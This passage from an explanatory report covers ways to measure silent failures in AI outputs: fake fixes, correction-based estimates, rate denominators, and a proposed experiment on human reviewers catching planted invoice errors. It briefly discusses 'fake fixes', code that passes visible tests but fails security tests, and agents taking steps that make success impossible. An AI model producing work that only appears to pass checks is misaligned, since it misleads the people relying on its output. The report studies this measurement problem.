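Biolo and colleagues instead count "fake fixes", which are submissions that pass the visible functional tests but fail at least one security test. That security test can be a visible one, so the count can include failures that participants could see before they submitted, which are not silent. They also divide the count by the total number of submissions.

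In a pilot with eight doctoral students and 16 submissions in each condition, there were two fake fixes without the AI and none with it. The researchers expect the opposite, but the difference is well within chance. Even with no fake fixes in 16 submissions, the true rate with the AI could be as high as 17%. Only 8 of the submissions with the AI and 9 of those without it passed the ordinary tests, so the two fake fixes were 12% of all submissions without the AI but 22% of those that passed. The researchers plan to include 60 freelance developers in the full study.

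Hidden tests find only the faults that their author thought of, so the measured failure rate is again a minimum. The tests also lose their value if the people or models that write the code learn what is in them, so a company would have to keep replacing them.

### Later reverts, refunds and corrections

A company can also wait for people to discover faults. It counts the reverts, refunds and corrections that follow a month's outputs and divides by the number of outputs to get the observed rate. If people eventually discover a share u of the faults, the true rate is the observed rate divided by u. With 36 corrections among 10,000 records, the observed rate is 0.36%. The true rate is 0.72% if people discover half of the faults and 3.6% if they discover a tenth.

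The method works best when an independent source finds nearly every case. *Evaluation of Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies for High-Risk Women in Beijing* matched the records of 7,500 screened women to the city's cancer registry. The registry listed 30 breast cancers among them, of which screening had missed 16 (53%). Some of the 16 may have been too small to see at the time, so later outcomes can also overstate a reviewer's error rate.

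No registry records wrong payments, and overpaid suppliers are less likely to complain than underpaid ones. If the company receives 12 complaints about underpayment and one supplier returns an overpayment, about 11 more overpayments may have gone unreported. This estimate assumes the AI is as likely to read an amount too high as too low, which the company could test with a small audit.

The count also depends on how long the company waits. Some of Wu's failures stayed silent for weeks, so a rate calculated after seven days would have left them out. Last month's rate will therefore tend to look better than the rate from a year ago, even if nothing has improved. A fair comparison gives failures from both periods the same amount of time to surface.

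### Shares of failures, runs and fields

Published silent failure rates often have different denominators. Suppose the company's AI produces 1,000 invoice records with 40 fields each, and 50 of the records are wrong. The schema check rejects 10 of them, and the other 40 pass with one wrong field each.

| The 40 silent failures as a share of | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all failures | 50 | 80% |
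| all records | 1,000 | 4% |
| all fields | 40,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose a new model stops making the 10 errors that the schema check rejected. All the remaining failures are silent, so the first rate rises to 100%, while the other two stay the same. Anyone who saw only the first rate would think the new model was worse.

The published figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. The 75% in *MAESTRO* is a share of failures, the 16.5% for insecure code is a share of runs, and the 31.7% of values that Brach and colleagues corrected is a share of fields. The 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused is a catch rate, not a silent failure rate.

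Even two rates with the same denominator may describe different mixes of tasks. Naagarajan and Streif found that 11% of failed runs contained a step that made success impossible, but this average combines about 2% for shop tasks with nearly 40% for airline tasks. The same agent would have had a different average on a different mix of tasks.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as wrong. Venkat and Anjali tested GPT-5.1 on 1,534 questions about databases, and 54.2% of its answers were correct by the benchmark's rule, which requires exactly the same result as the answer key. Venkat and Anjali consider this rule too strict, partly because it rejects 0.83 where the key has 83%. A person would accept either, but a program designed for percentages might read 0.83 as less than one percent, so the right rule depends on who or what uses the answer.

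### A fair comparison

To find out whether people catch fewer errors when a machine will use the output, an experiment should vary the output's format and its user separately. Researchers could start with 200 invoices and plant one error in the AI's reading of each, such as a wrong amount, a swapped account number or a missing item. They would then write each reading both as a short paragraph and as a database record, containing the same facts and error. They would tell reviewers half of the time that a colleague will read the output, and the other half that a payment program will act on it the same evening.

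This gives four versions of each error. A computer would choose at random which version each reviewer sees, and nobody would see the same invoice twice. Every reviewer would see all four versions across different invoices, so a careful reviewer would raise the catch rate equally in each. The scanned invoice, the time allowed and the effort needed to report an error would be the same throughout.

Most of the outputs should be correct, both to measure false alarms and to keep errors rare, so the sample has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, researchers need about 385 judgments of faulty outputs for each type of output, or 770 in all. If 5% of the outputs are faulty, reviewers have to judge 15,400 outputs. Each of 60 reviewers would then judge about 257 outputs, about 13 of them faulty. Researchers can use the same judgments to compare the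 two stated users.

These numbers are based on the assumption that every judgment is independent, which is too optimistic because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which planted errors in scientific manuscripts, accounted for this by sorting the judgments into 145 groups, one for each error. An experiment with human reviewers would also have to account for differences between reviewers.

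If people caught fewer errors in the records regardless of the stated user, the format would be responsible, and a clearer screen might help. If they caught fewer whenever they believed a program was the user, the company would do better to change what it tells them. The effect of the format might also depend on the stated user, but researchers would need about four times as many judgments to detect an interaction as large as the drop above.

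The design can't cover every kind of output. A picture of an invoice can show the same wrong amount as a record, but a picture of a chair with five legs has no equivalent in a payment database. Code is also hard to match, because one wrong line can affect thousands of invoices.

The experiment would measure only how many errors reviewers catch in the outputs they receive. The company's own records should show how many outputs reviewers receive. To measure how quickly people find errors in outputs already in use, the company could leave a harmless error, such as the wrong office colour code, in some of the paragraphs and records it releases, and note how long it takes somebody to report each one.
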